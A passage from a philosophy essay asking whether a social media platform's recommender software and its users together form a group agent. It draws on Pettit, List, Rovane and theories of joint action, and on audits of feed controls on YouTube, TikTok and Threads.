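But an agent's attitudes involve more than what it does at one moment. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) argues that a group agent must also have a settled way of updating its attitudes when circumstances change, and must keep it when its staff change. For a corporation, unlike for the strangers on the beach, there is a fact about what it would do in many situations that have not happened.

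How X's feed would respond to a flood of a new kind of provocative post depends partly on the company, which has revised its rules in response to such posts before. If the collective's attitudes include dispositions like this one, the base has to include the company, and it becomes difficult to separate the collective from the larger agent that contains the company. Alternatively, the collective could have only the dispositions that the software and users have when the company does not intervene. On X, these attitudes would be short-lived because the company revises its weights so often.

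Adding the company to the base would not make it a member, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Brian Epstein's view that what a group does can depend on people outside it. For example, an assembly may be unable to act until a sergeant at arms, who is not a member, convenes a meeting. A court's verdict depends not only on its judges but also on whether its procedure is to vote on the premises or on the conclusion.

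List writes that what a group agent does is determined by what its members do under the group's organisational structure. Someone who believes that users are members could therefore treat the software as that structure, much like an elaborate voting procedure. Unlike a voting procedure, however, the software predicts what the members will do. Those predictions are the clearest candidates for the collective's representations, so the software would do much of the collective's thinking even if it were only a structure.

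### Constituting an agent and causing one

Users could relate to an agent in at least three ways. They could be part of its environment, like the room around a thermostat. They could be components, like the cells of a body. Or they could be members, like the judges of a court, who belong to the group as agents in their own right.

List's distinction between constituting an agent and causing it helps to separate the environment from the other two. People constitute a group agent, but they usually only cause an AI system to be as it is, by designing it and putting it into operation. List compares this to parents, who play a large part in making their children who they are, though an adult child is a separate agent. The attitudes of an AI system need not supervene on anybody's attitudes, since the system can change while its designers stay the same.

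For most of what happens inside a recommender system, users look like causes rather than parts of the system. If every user left a platform, the software would still have its learned parameters a minute later and could still assemble a feed for a test account. By contrast, a court whose judges had all resigned could not decide anything. Users' past clicks explain the software's predictions in the way that past lessons explain what a pupil knows.

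List also notes that AI systems, once running, may need little or no human input. Recommender systems do need it, because their predictions would soon be out of date without new clicks. But providing this input doesn't make users part of the agent, just as a room isn't part of the thermostat that measures its temperature.

Engagement, on the other hand, does consist of what users do, since there is no watch time if nobody watches. But this doesn't make users part of an agent whose goal is engagement, because people can constitute the quantity an agent tries to increase without being part of the agent. For example, a hospital's recovery rate consists of its patients' recoveries, and the hospital may do everything it can to raise that rate, but the patients are not members of the hospital.

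A better case for constitution is that users and software share the work of deliberating, which involves both thinking of options and comparing them. On a social media platform, users supply the options by writing posts and making videos, and the software compares them using other users' reactions. If we would count both tasks as thinking when one person did them, it is at least reasonable to say that users do some of the collective's thinking. This argument is stronger for people who post than for people who only watch, although viewers' reactions help determine which options look good.

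According to Harris (2020), individuals constitute a group of a certain kind when they have the structure characteristic of groups of that kind. Several people become a string quartet, for example, by filling the four parts and playing together. On this view, whether users constitute a group agent depends on what structure a group agent has and whether the users and the software together have it, which we can't tell by looking at each user separately.

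### Unwitting members

Most people who watch a video don't think about helping anything pursue a goal. Cristianini and colleagues think users can still belong to the group agent, but several well-known theories of acting together suggest they can't.

Margaret Gilbert's theory requires the members of a collective to make a joint commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, each person must openly express readiness to be committed together with the others, and nobody can then withdraw without the others' agreement. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for Sue, she is entitled to rebuke him. Users of a platform make no such commitment. Agreeing to the company's terms of service doesn't commit them to each other, so they have no right to complain when another user deletes the app.

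According to Michael Bratman, people share an intention when each intends that they do something together and intends that their plans fit together. If two people want to paint a house together, but one wants it all green and the other all purple, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. Users of a feed rarely meet even the first condition, because they rarely intend that "we" keep one another watching.

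Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller required something that sounds weaker. Each person must intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the group mutually believes this. John Searle objected with the example of business school graduates who have all learned about the invisible hand. Each tries to get rich, believing that this is how to do their part in helping humanity. They seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they aren't acting together. A user who scrolled in the belief that this improved the feed for everybody would be in the same position. Tuomela's later theory is stricter and requires reasons that all the participants share as a group.

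Users therefore don't act together in these philosophers' sense. They could still belong to a group agent, because someone can be part of one without acting together with others in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an American physics student during the space race, whose research the government funds in order to beat the Soviet Union. The student only wants a career and a family and doesn't care about the race. The United States may still be an agent that is trying to win it, with the student as one of its constituents.

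Pettit takes a position between these views. Members of a group agent must go along with it intentionally, but in a weak sense that requires only foresight. Climbers who know that a mountain is dangerous intentionally risk their health in this sense, even though they wish there were no risk. Members also need not participate voluntarily, so a worker who would starve without the job is still a member of the firm. But Pettit would hardly count someone as a member if they did not foresee that their actions would contribute to what the group does.

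By this standard, some users are better candidates for membership than others. Musicians who study X's ranking and write their posts to suit it know that they are contributing to how the system works. People who have noticed that the feed learns from their clicks know a little, perhaps only that it will show them more of the same. Someone who believes that the feed is chronological does not know that they are contributing. The company's employees easily meet the whole standard, but even the musicians may not, since Pettit also expects members to accept that others have roles to play and to assume that the group has reasonably reliable procedures.

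Pettit supports the requirement by comparing people with animals. A colony of ants can be an agent even though each ant follows more or less mechanical routines, and a flock of birds may find food because each bird moves towards any food it detects and stays close to its neighbours. Pettit assumes that humans can't form a group agent through a mechanism they are unaware of. People regard what they do as their own actions, for which others can hold them responsible, and not as reflexes.

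This is a good reason to deny that users are like ants, but it doesn't show that members must know what they are contributing to. A person can choose a video deliberately, and be responsible for choosing it, without knowing that the choice will change what a stranger sees tomorrow. Pettit excludes such people from membership mainly because it is hard to imagine them as members. List, by contrast, allows that people may contribute to a group agent's actions "unwittingly or involuntarily", as ingredients in its organisational structure.

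An ingredient in a structure may be closer to a component than to a member in the ordinary sense. If the collective is an agent and its unwitting users are part of it, it is an unusual agent. Like an ant colony, it is built from parts that don't know what they are building, but its parts have their own reasons and can leave. Pettit assumes that no such agent exists among humans, so one clear case would refute the assumption.

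## Whether the collective holds together as one agent

Even if users are parts of a larger whole, that whole may not be a single agent. An agent's beliefs, goals and actions need to cohere with one another in a way that they don't need to cohere with those of other agents. This coherence, called rational unity, makes them the beliefs, goals and actions of a single agent. For example, one person can believe that a shop closes at six while a neighbour believes it closes at seven, and neither has made a logical error, but a person who held both beliefs would have a reason to give one up.

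### Where one agent stops and another starts

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) uses rational unity to draw the boundaries between agents. On this account, an agent has a point of view from which it deliberates, working out what would be best given everything it thinks. To do this, it has to remove contradictions among its beliefs, rank its values, identify its options and work out what its thoughts imply together. Agents often deliberate badly or act without deliberating, but they are still agents if they are committed to deliberating in this way and so can criticise themselves when they fall short.

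A single agent's thoughts can be spread across several people's minds. Rovane's main example is the philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Some professors wanted two foreign languages, some wanted serious logic, and some wanted nothing beyond the dissertation. Separate votes on each requirement could have produced an incoherent programme. Even if the professors had voted on complete packages, those who chose the same package might have had different reasons. The only explanation the department could have given its students was that the vote went that way.

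According to Rovane, the department needed to pool everyone's considerations and work out what they jointly implied. For example, if a language requirement is useless unless students reach a high level, the department should ask whether the same is true of a logic requirement. Rovane personally opposed every requirement except the dissertation, but helped the department weigh considerations that someone deciding alone would have ignored.

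Rovane concludes that this part of a professor's thinking belongs to the department rather than the professor, whose own point of view becomes "somewhat smaller than human size". One human can also contain several points of view. For example, a student from a very traditional immigrant home who attends an elite high school may deliberate from one point of view at home and another at school. The size of an agent depends on the projects that call for coherence, such as a career, a degree programme or a term's schoolwork. Rovane argues that no agent comes ready-made, because an agent's unity always takes effort and will to achieve.

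List and Pettit ask only that a group's attitudes be consistent most of the time, and don't require its members to deliberate from a common stock of reasons. Pettit describes a simple way to keep the discursive dilemma from making a group inconsistent. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If they find a conflict, they discuss which vote to reject. Rovane objects that members can still vote the same way for unrelated reasons. If the group has no reasons of its own, it has nothing to guide it when it returns to the subject.

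O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, thinks members' reasons matter more for some questions than for others. People can sensibly agree on a plan for different reasons, as long as it gives each of them what they want. But if a group has to judge whether measles inoculation causes autism, and one member says yes because it is Tuesday, counting that vote makes the group less rational.

O'Madagain raises the further problem that a group's conclusions can depend on the order in which it considers claims. Suppose that two thirds of a group accept p, two thirds accept "if p then q", and two thirds reject q. If the group votes on the first two claims and follows the logic, it must accept q. If it votes on p and q instead, it must reject "if p then q", though no one's opinions have changed. Any principle for choosing the order would need its own argument, whose steps the group would also have to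 take in some order. O'Madagain grants that individuals are in much the same position, since they don't control the order in which they become convinced of things, and their reasons also come to an end. It would be unfair to deny that a group is an agent for lacking a kind of unity that people also lack.

### What could unify a platform

The scoring formula is the most obvious source of unity on a platform, because its weights set how much likes, replies and reports count relative to one another. Each post's total score is a crude assessment that combines several considerations.

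Experiments can unify the rest of the system. Companies commonly test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of others. If the search, notifications and ranking teams all have to raise the same metric in these tests, such as the share of users who return the following week, their work will tend to serve the same end even if the teams never meet.

Rovane's account of the Manhattan Project suggests that this kind of unity leaves out joint reasoning. General Groves, the officer in charge, wanted to isolate the teams of scientists from one another for security. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they meet to work out the joint significance of their findings, and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend. A shared metric lets isolated teams coordinate, but only on whether a number went up. Suppose two teams each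 test one extra notification a day, and each finds that more users return. When both changes go live, users may find two extra notifications so irritating that they turn off all notifications. Neither experiment would have revealed this, so somebody has to think about the two results together.

Other parts of a platform use different scales. Advertisers typically compete for places in the feed through an auction, which may rank adverts by expected revenue. An advertiser who bids $2 per click, for an advert with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a click, offers an expected 2 cents each time it is shown. The formula for ranking posts doesn't convert a score of 0.58 into cents, so the operating company has to decide how much engagement it will give up for an extra cent.

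Moderation rules can remove the post that would have scored highest. This can still be coherent, because an agent can pursue a goal within limits, as a driver in a hurry still stops at red lights. The conflict is greater if the ranking model learns to favour the kinds of posts that moderators keep removing, since one part of the system then undoes the work of another.

People also have conflicting desires, but they can recognise a conflict as their own and try to resolve it. On a platform, the company's staff do this by setting the exchange rates, choosing the metric and deciding what to do when adverts drive viewers away. Users may complain about the adverts, but the trade-off between advertising revenue and watch time is not a conflict among their own aims. By Rovane's standard, most of the unity on a platform is therefore evidence that the company is an agent. The scoring formula implements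 what the company's staff decide after deliberating among themselves, and users take no part in that deliberation.

### One agent, billions or none

Every user sees a different feed, but this does not by itself rule out a single agent, because the software's representations can be coherent even when the feeds contradict each other. Those representations are predictions about what people will do. The software might show one person a video that says vaccines are safe and another person a video that says they are deadly. A speaker who sincerely asserted both would be incoherent, but the software is predicting that the first person will watch one video and the second person will watch the other, and both predictions can be true.

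Users' feeds share a model that engineers train on everybody's behaviour, so a click in Lisbon can affect a feed in Seoul. This is a reason against treating each user and their feed as a separate agent, which would make billions of small agents, even though each pair has its own feedback loop and much of what happens in it depends on one person's habits. Similarly, when a chess master plays forty people at once, the master makes different moves on each board, but we count one master and forty opponents rather than forty agents that each combine an opponent with a share of the master.

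Rovane's account gives a further reason to doubt that a user and a feed form one agent. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and then thinks, "I should have stopped at eleven," is trying to make sleep, work and entertainment fit together in one life. They aren't trying to fit in the feed's ranking objective, so on this account the agent includes the person but not the feed.

It is simpler to treat the late-night scrolling as weakness of will, which Rovane counts as a failing of one agent. A defender of the billions could reply that the scrolling and the regret belong to different points of view, like the student's at home and at school. But Rovane's test for a separate point of view is that others can engage with it, for example by asking for its reasons. The student could explain at school why a choice made sense there, whereas nobody deliberates from the standpoint of the scrolling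 together with the software.

The collective as a whole does even worse by this standard. Rovane uses the account as a measure, not as a realistic picture of how very large groups make decisions. By this measure, the further a group's workings are from the account, the weaker the grounds for calling the group an agent. The closest thing to group deliberation on a platform is the pooling of users' records. The software infers from millions of reactions how people will respond to a new post, which no user could do alone. But users only supply the evidence, as patients do in a clinical trial, and take no part in the inference.

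On Rovane's account, the individual people and the company are agents, but the users and software together do not form an agent. On List and Pettit's weaker account, a coherent set of predictions and a single objective may be enough for one agent, though both are in the software.

In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, the economist Robert Sugden questions whether groups need this kind of coherence. He points out that combining judgments is central to List and Pettit's analysis of group agency. A group needs a procedure that makes its judgments consistent only if it needs consistent judgments. Governments have subsidised tobacco farmers while paying for campaigns against smoking, and it would be odd to conclude that they were not agents.

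If Sugden's doubt is justified, the separate advertising auctions and moderation rules don't count against the collective being an agent, but that gives us no reason to believe it is one. Traffic also lacks a consistent set of judgments, so we would need a criterion other than coherence to distinguish an agent from traffic.

### Pettit's dilemma

For Pettit, whether a collective holds together as one agent depends on robustness, the persistence of its goal-seeking pattern through change. The pattern can persist through changes in members, as when a court keeps to its rulings after all the judges who made them have retired. It can also persist through changes in circumstances, as when the robot sets a cylinder upright wherever the cylinder falls.

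An agent needs more than a little flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call it an agent, because it copes only with changes in the angle of the light. The strangers who form a chain to rescue a swimmer fail to be a group agent for a different reason. The way they are organised doesn't determine what they would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and had seen a child on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what helpful individuals would do.

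Drivers in a traffic jam can together block an ambulance without any of them trying to. This outcome is not robust either, because the jam would not move to a side street if the ambulance turned into one.

A market is a harder case because its patterns are often robust. Prices tend to bring supply and demand into line despite failed harvests and changes in who is buying and selling. Markets can even appear to resist interference. When a government caps rents, some landlords ask new tenants for a large payment in return for the keys. These payments can be explained by landlords wanting more money and tenants wanting somewhere to live, without supposing that the housing market is an agent pursuing higher rents.

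Pettit turns this into a dilemma for anyone who believes in group agents that form without their members' commitment. Suppose a collection of people reliably produces a result even as its members and their circumstances change. If the members' own aims explain the pattern, as in a market, we don't need a group agent to explain it. If not, something must lead the members to pursue a result they otherwise wouldn't. Pettit argues that only their commitment to a shared voice could do this.

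A voice, in this sense, is whatever states the group's beliefs and goals. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a group could appoint one person as its spokesperson or follow the majority. Pettit thinks a group usually has to construct its voice, for example by voting and then correcting inconsistencies. What the voice says determines the group's attitudes, rather than reporting ones it already had, because the members have agreed to act on what it says. If a company's board announces that the company will leave a country, the staff start closing the offices there, whatever they think of the decision.

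A platform's users have no shared voice. The company speaks for itself, but no one speaks for its software and users together. If Pettit is right, the collective isn't an agent, however robust its patterns are.

The dilemma also affects what would count as evidence that the collective is one agent. If people found ways around X's penalty for posts that fish for replies and the arguments returned, this would resemble the robot's response to a fallen cylinder, but also the landlords' response to a rent cap. Some authors want attention and some readers enjoy a quarrel, and those aims might be enough to explain why the arguments would return.

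### Software that adapts to each person

The dilemma leaves out a case, because Pettit assumes that no hidden mechanism can organise people into a group agent. A recommender system isn't secret, but it can influence people without their knowing how. It adapts to each of them and doesn't ask them to commit to anything.

On a hypothetical platform, half the users like football and half like cooking. Each user watches 10 minutes of video a day if the software shows their favourite subject, and 2 minutes if it shows something else. Once the software has learned who likes what, average viewing is 10 minutes a day. Gardeners then replace all the football fans. On the first day, the software shows the newcomers football, they watch for 2 minutes, and the average falls to 6. The software then tries other subjects and learns that the newcomers like gardening, and the average returns to 10. If the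 software had followed a fixed rule of showing football to half the users and cooking to the other half, the average would have stayed at 6.

The pattern can also survive a change in circumstances. Suppose the football fans stay but the season ends, and they watch only 2 minutes of old matches. If the software learns to recommend documentaries about players, which they watch for 7 minutes, the average recovers from 6 to 8.5 minutes.

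In this example, no user is committed to a shared voice or trying to keep the average high. Users' aims explain why each of them watches a particular video, but not why the average recovers after different people with different aims arrive. It recovers because the software learns, finding for each new person some existing interest that leads to more watching. A pattern can therefore be robust in both of Pettit's ways without a common aim or a common commitment.

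Pettit could reply that this is another market. Each user acts on their own aims given what the feed offers, as buyers do given the prices in a shop. Prices also adjust to whoever is trading. But in an ordinary market, no trader or mechanism needs a target for the total amount of trade. On the imaginary platform, the software has a ranking objective, and it changes what it shows people until it finds something that raises watch time. The platform does differ from a market in this respect, but the difference is in its software.

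### Whether the software is the agent and users its surroundings

Because of this difference, one could object that the software is the agent and the users are what it acts on. We explain the robot's ability to cope with cylinders of many sizes by describing the robot, and we don't consider the cylinders part of it.

Swapping parts of the platform supports the rejoinder. When gardeners replace football fans, the software restores the old level of watching, but if a chronological list replaced the software, the gardeners and cooks would not restore it. In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people engaged more when they had the algorithmic feed, which is consistent with this argument. But the researchers changed the feed only for the participants. If X abolished ranking altogether, authors and readers might adapt in ways the experiment could not detect.

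Defenders of the collective could object that some parts of an agent matter more than others. A person would remain the same agent after a kidney transplant, but not after a brain transplant. The fact that the kidney can be replaced doesn't show that it was part of the person's surroundings.

The objection shows that being replaceable doesn't exclude users from the agent, though users are less like kidneys than like a dictator's subjects. Pettit notes that if a group lets one person decide everything, we might describe it as a single individual made powerful by the people who carry out that individual's wishes. Similarly, we could describe the software as an agent, or as the company's tool, that can do more because people give it posts and reactions. This description also fits the fact that users, unlike kidneys, have their own aims.

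Defenders can better reply that users do some of the adapting. If nobody had made any gardening videos, average watch time would have stayed at 6 minutes until an author noticed the newcomers and made some. But the author's own wish for an audience explains the new videos, just as a shopkeeper's wish for customers explains why the shop starts to stock spades. We can explain the adaptation by the author's aims and the software's objective, without positing a further agent that includes both author and software.

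The software's own robustness is also limited. It can adapt to new users, tastes and subjects, a wider range of changes than a sunflower can handle. But it has no way to respond if a rival offers the same videos without adverts or a court bans one of its features. Users would each decide whether to leave, and the way they and the software are organised doesn't determine what they would do together. The company could cut its prices, appeal against the ruling or rebuild the software. The software may keep engagement high by itself over days and weeks, but over years it depends on the company to make changes, as YouTube did when it switched the software's target from clicks to watch time.

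### What the collective would explain

The rejoinder depends on a judgment about explanation. List's test is whether we can make sense of a group's behaviour without treating the group as an agent. If we can't, we are justified in believing that it is one, at least until we have a better theory that doesn't treat it as an agent. The answer is partly empirical, so it can differ between companies and platforms. List finds the case for firms plausible and even suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

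The collective passes this test only if it explains something that the software, the company and the individual users do not. The software's learning explains why watch time recovers when the audience changes, and the company's decisions explain why the weights change. If posts become angrier, the explanation may be that angry posts get more replies, the formula rewards replies, and the people posting learn from the response. Brady and colleagues could explain the growth of outrage they measured on Twitter by how individual users learned from likes and shares.

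A result that persisted even when everything changed at once would be a more promising case for the collective. Suppose a company replaces its ranking model, revises the weights and loses half its users, and the same kinds of quarrels return each time in a new form. An analyst who treated the collective as an agent that seeks quarrels could predict their return without knowing how it would happen. That prediction would be useful, which is what matters in Dennett's test for agency.

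List's test is harder to pass because the attribution has to be indispensable. The analyst could make the same prediction from the facts that authors want attention, readers respond to provocation and every version of the software promotes what gets a response. From these facts, the analyst could also work out how to stop the quarrels, for instance by not counting replies in the ranking. To forecast what a new weight will do on X, an analyst has to consider authors' individual aims to work out how they will try to exploit it. By contrast, an economist can often predict, without asking what each director wants, that a firm will raise its prices when its costs rise.

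Nobody can follow billions of users individually, so scientists may need a simpler description of a platform and its users, but that description doesn't have to mention goals. Epidemiologists can forecast a wave of infections without tracing every infection or supposing that the epidemic is trying to spread. Researchers could likewise use a statistical model to predict how much people on a platform will watch or quarrel, without treating the platform and its users as an agent. To show that it is necessary to treat the collective as an agent, defenders of that view would have to find changes to a platform whose effects they could predict better by attributing a goal to the collective than by using such a model. Mathematical tests for agency are attempts to make this comparison precise.

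## Whether the collective responds to reasons

A system can pursue a goal without being able to consider whether it should. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, and in a sense the cold is its reason for doing so. It would still turn the heating on if someone told it that the tenant couldn't afford the gas.

Philosophers speak of responding to reasons in two senses. The first is adjusting to evidence about how to reach a goal. The second is recognising and acting on considerations about what ought to be done, including whether to pursue the goal at all. A recommender system can respond in the first sense, since it learns what people will watch and changes what it shows them. List thinks animals respond to reasons only in this sense. We can influence what they do, but not by giving them moral reasons, and they can't justify their behaviour to us.

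If the collective could recognise what ought to be done, it would be more like a company or a court than an ant colony.

### Noticing a reason and acting on it

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act in line with them. A smoker who knows that the risk of cancer is a good reason to quit, and lights another cigarette anyway, is receptive to that reason but doesn't react to it.

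Fischer and Ravizza demand more of an agent's ability to recognise reasons (receptivity) than of its ability to act on them (reactivity). A responsible agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. For example, someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a concert ticket should think the same of $2,000. Some of the reasons the agent recognises must also be moral. But the agent only has to be capable of acting on a good reason in some possible situation, so a smoker who recognises good reasons to quit and keeps smoking can still be responsible for it.

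One way to test for receptivity is to change the reason and keep everything else the same. Suppose two users click "not interested" on a video about sports betting. One dislikes the presenter, and the other is trying to give up gambling. A friend who knew this would look for a better presenter for the first user and avoid showing betting videos to the second. The software receives the same click from both. It might distinguish them by their other behaviour, but this could give the wrong result, because the person trying to quit may find betting videos harder to resist.

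### Standing by what one says

Under Pettit's idea of conversability, an agent should also be able to speak for itself and be held to what it says. Suppose someone tells a friend, "I intend to come to your party," and doesn't come. They could easily excuse themselves by saying that they were wrong about their own intentions or that they changed their mind. Pettit says that a person who avows an intention gives up the first excuse, and a person who pledges it gives up both. Giving up these excuses makes it riskier to speak falsely, so others have more reason to believe them.

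Groups can also make commitments. A group's authorised spokesperson settles what it intends, so the group can't plead that the spokesperson misread its mind. It can also pledge to act if keeping its word is valuable enough to sustain the intention. It can't pledge a belief in the same way, because new evidence might change the belief. Pettit thinks groups probably need this capacity for commitment to deal with their creditors, customers and workers.

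Suppose a video app answers a click on "not interested" with the message "We'll show you fewer videos like this", but similar videos keep appearing. The user can hold the company to the message because its staff wrote it, and the company can explain the failure, apologise or fix the problem. The message doesn't commit the other users to anything. The collective has no voice, which is already a problem under Pettit's dilemma, so it can't make a promise or admit breaking one.

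Connecting a chatbot to the feed wouldn't be enough to give the collective a voice, because nobody would have agreed to act on what the chatbot said. It could announce that the platform no longer wants to promote gambling, but the announcement would be empty if the ranking stayed the same and users kept posting betting tips.

### What a click on "not interested" does

Several audits have measured how strongly feeds react to users' objections. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, September 2022) used YouTube recommendation data shared by 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension gave them a "Stop Recommending" button that pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for each user. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those users had rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing a video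 from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a much larger effect using simulated users. In August 2022, each of these automated accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried to stop YouTube from recommending it. Clicking "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods tested had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video.

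Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The simulated users rejected one unwanted video after another and watched nothing else, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected. Real users may not find the button at all. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% didn't know it existed.

Both audits are more than four years old, and YouTube may work differently today. A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested TikTok's mobile app. The researchers found a way to copy one account's viewing history to others, which let them treat accounts with the same history differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last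 figure was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

The researchers then ran a longer experiment five times for each of three topics. Accounts first showed interest in the topic, then objected to it over the next 200 videos by skipping or clicking "Not Interested". After that, some accounts started watching the topic again, while matching accounts continued to object. The researchers counted a relapse when an account that had gone back to watching saw significantly more of the topic than its match.

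| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share without showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to show that the topics differ. The accounts also didn't take up new interests, which people might do. But the experiment shows that the feed can react strongly to an objection and still return to the topic when the user's behaviour changes.

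Recommending betting videos again makes sense as a prediction, because someone who has started watching them again will probably watch more. But if the user objected because they were trying to stop gambling, their reason matters most when they lapse. A friend who had agreed to keep cigarettes away from someone wouldn't start offering them after seeing that person smoke one. The software appears to use both the objection and the lapse as evidence of what the user will watch. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it reacts to the objection without being receptive to the reason behind it.

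Users seem to take what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude toward recommender systems, treating them as things to manage instead of participants in our moral practices (Piovarchy, 2023, *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*). In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), one participant described finishing a long video and then having to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. One of them spoke of letting the system "cool down".

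### Complaints and campaigns

In a written complaint, a user can give the reason that a click leaves out. Suppose the user who is trying to quit gambling writes to the company that its feed is pushing betting videos at people with an addiction. An employee can understand this, ask for evidence, disagree or take the matter to a committee. List points out that many corporations have ethics committees and compliance departments, which let them judge what is permissible and act on it. The complaint may go unread, but if the company accepts it, staff can filter out betting videos or change the videos' scores for all users.

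In that case the company has responded to a reason and changed the feed. Similarly, when a tenant decides to save gas and turns down the thermostat, we credit the tenant with the decision. A larger agent that includes the company may well be conversable, but the company is what makes it so.

A public campaign addresses both the company and its users. Mozilla used its findings to launch a petition asking YouTube for controls that work and for a ranking that gives users' feedback more weight. Such a petition can start the sort of exchange that conversability requires, in which the company answers with an argument, for instance that filtering out whole topics would narrow what people see, and critics reply.

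Campaigners can also persuade users directly. Suppose 1,000 people watch a stunt video every day, and a campaign convinces 400 of them that children are copying the stunts. Those 400 stop watching, and the drop in views leads the software to show such videos less often, even to people who never heard of the campaign. A moral reason has then changed the feed without any decision by the company, which is probably the best example of the collective responding to a reason.

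However, the feed would change in the same way if the 400 people had believed a false rumour that the video contained a virus, or had just grown tired of stunts. Only the users assess the argument, since the software just registers that they have left.

A defender could point out that votes don't record reasons either. A committee that votes to ban stunts will ban them whether its members were thinking of children or viruses. But anyone who disagrees with the committee can ask its members to defend the result and vote again. The 400 users decided only what to watch themselves. They made no decision about what the platform should show other people, so nobody can defend or reconsider one.

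Users who publicly object to a video may even help it. If the ranking objective rewards replies, a reply explaining why the video is harmful can raise the video's score, just as an admirer's reply would. Correcting for this again depends on the company's judgement.

### Asking for a different feed

Since February 2026, users of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, have been able to ask in ordinary language to see more or less of a topic in their feeds. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the AI-powered tool, which can, for example, show fewer posts about a television show that the user hasn't caught up on. The user writes a post that begins with "Dear Algo" and states the request. According to Social Media Today, the request lasts three days, and the user can cancel it early. Users can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their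 own feeds.

Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature* reports that users had been writing posts jokingly addressed to the algorithm, asking for more of what interested them. The posts had no effect on the feed as requests, but the company noticed them and built the feature to make such requests work. Before that, a complaint could change the ranking only if the company acted on it.

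The new tool lets users express a judgement about their feed that may conflict with what they click on. For example, a person who can't resist celebrity gossip can ask for less of it. This improves on inferring everything from behaviour, but the system can follow such a request without considering whether there is a good reason for it.

For example, Engadget suggests the request "dear algo, stop showing me posts about sick pets". One user might add that their dog has just died, and another that the posts fraudulently collect donations for animals that don't exist. The dog's death is a reason to hide the posts from one grieving person for a while, probably for longer than three days, whereas fraud is a reason to remove them from everybody's feed. A language model could easily explain this difference, but as Meta describes the tool, a request changes which topics one person sees for a few days,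 whatever reason they give.

An agent that weighs reasons must also be able to turn down a request when the reasons against it are stronger. Suppose someone asks for more posts about losing weight, and their recent posts suggest that they have an eating disorder. A considerate friend would hesitate. A feed might refuse if the company had a rule for such cases, but the staff who wrote the rule would have done the weighing. If a language model judged each case instead, the software itself might begin to respond to reasons, but that wouldn't require users to be part of the agent.

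Reposting gives users a larger role. Suppose one person posts a request for fewer videos of street fights and argues that the attention encourages more fights. Others can discuss the argument and repost the request if they agree. If millions did so, a large share of the platform's feeds would change because users had judged that they should. But each repost changes only one person's feed and expires after three days, and people who disagree can ignore the request. The users are more like shoppers who join a boycott than members who decide on a policy for the group.

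### Borrowing judgement from users

The collective contains millions of people who can respond to reasons, so it might get this ability from them, as companies seem to do. List considers the worry that an organisation is conversable only because its members are, and replies that it matters only whether the organisation as a whole can respond to normative reasons, not how it does so.

A collective needs more than thoughtful members to borrow their ability to respond to reasons. Suppose an engineer at a video company thinks a new feature encourages children to stay up at night. The engineer can say so at a meeting, where a colleague may point out a mistake or suggest a different remedy. If the managers are convinced, they withdraw the feature for the reason the engineer gave, and can later tell parents why. At each step, somebody can examine the reason before passing it on. A company that ignored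 all its engineers would be unable to respond to reasons itself, even though its members could.

A platform's users are like those ignored engineers, at least where the ranking responds only to their behaviour. They can discuss the feed at length, even in posts that the feed distributes, but the ranking model uses these discussions mainly to predict what people will click on. The collective can't draw on users' judgement if that judgement has no way to affect the ranking.

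This obstacle is organisational, so a platform could remove it by letting users propose changes to the ranking, debate them and make binding decisions. Such a platform would have much of what Pettit asks for, including a voice, and would be a far stronger candidate for a group agent. It would also differ greatly from the platforms Cristianini and colleagues describe, whose users needn't know they are contributing to anything.

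### Group agents that are blind to some reasons

Piovarchy argues that we should blame some group agents for being unable to recognise a moral reason, although this inability usually counts as an excuse, as it does for a small child.

Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME, whose founders designed its procedures so that it can't consider environmental reasons or give up profit to protect nature. ACME cuts down rainforest and poisons the groundwater of the people who live there. On List and Pettit's view, an agent is responsible for a choice only if it can judge the options morally and control which it takes. ACME's procedures prevent this, so on their view ACME isn't responsible. But villagers who learned how ACME makes its decisions would hardly stop blaming it. Piovarchy calls a group "locally blind" if it can't consider certain reasons and "locally constrained" if it can recognise them but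 can't act on them, much as Fischer and Ravizza separate receptivity to reasons from reactivity to them.

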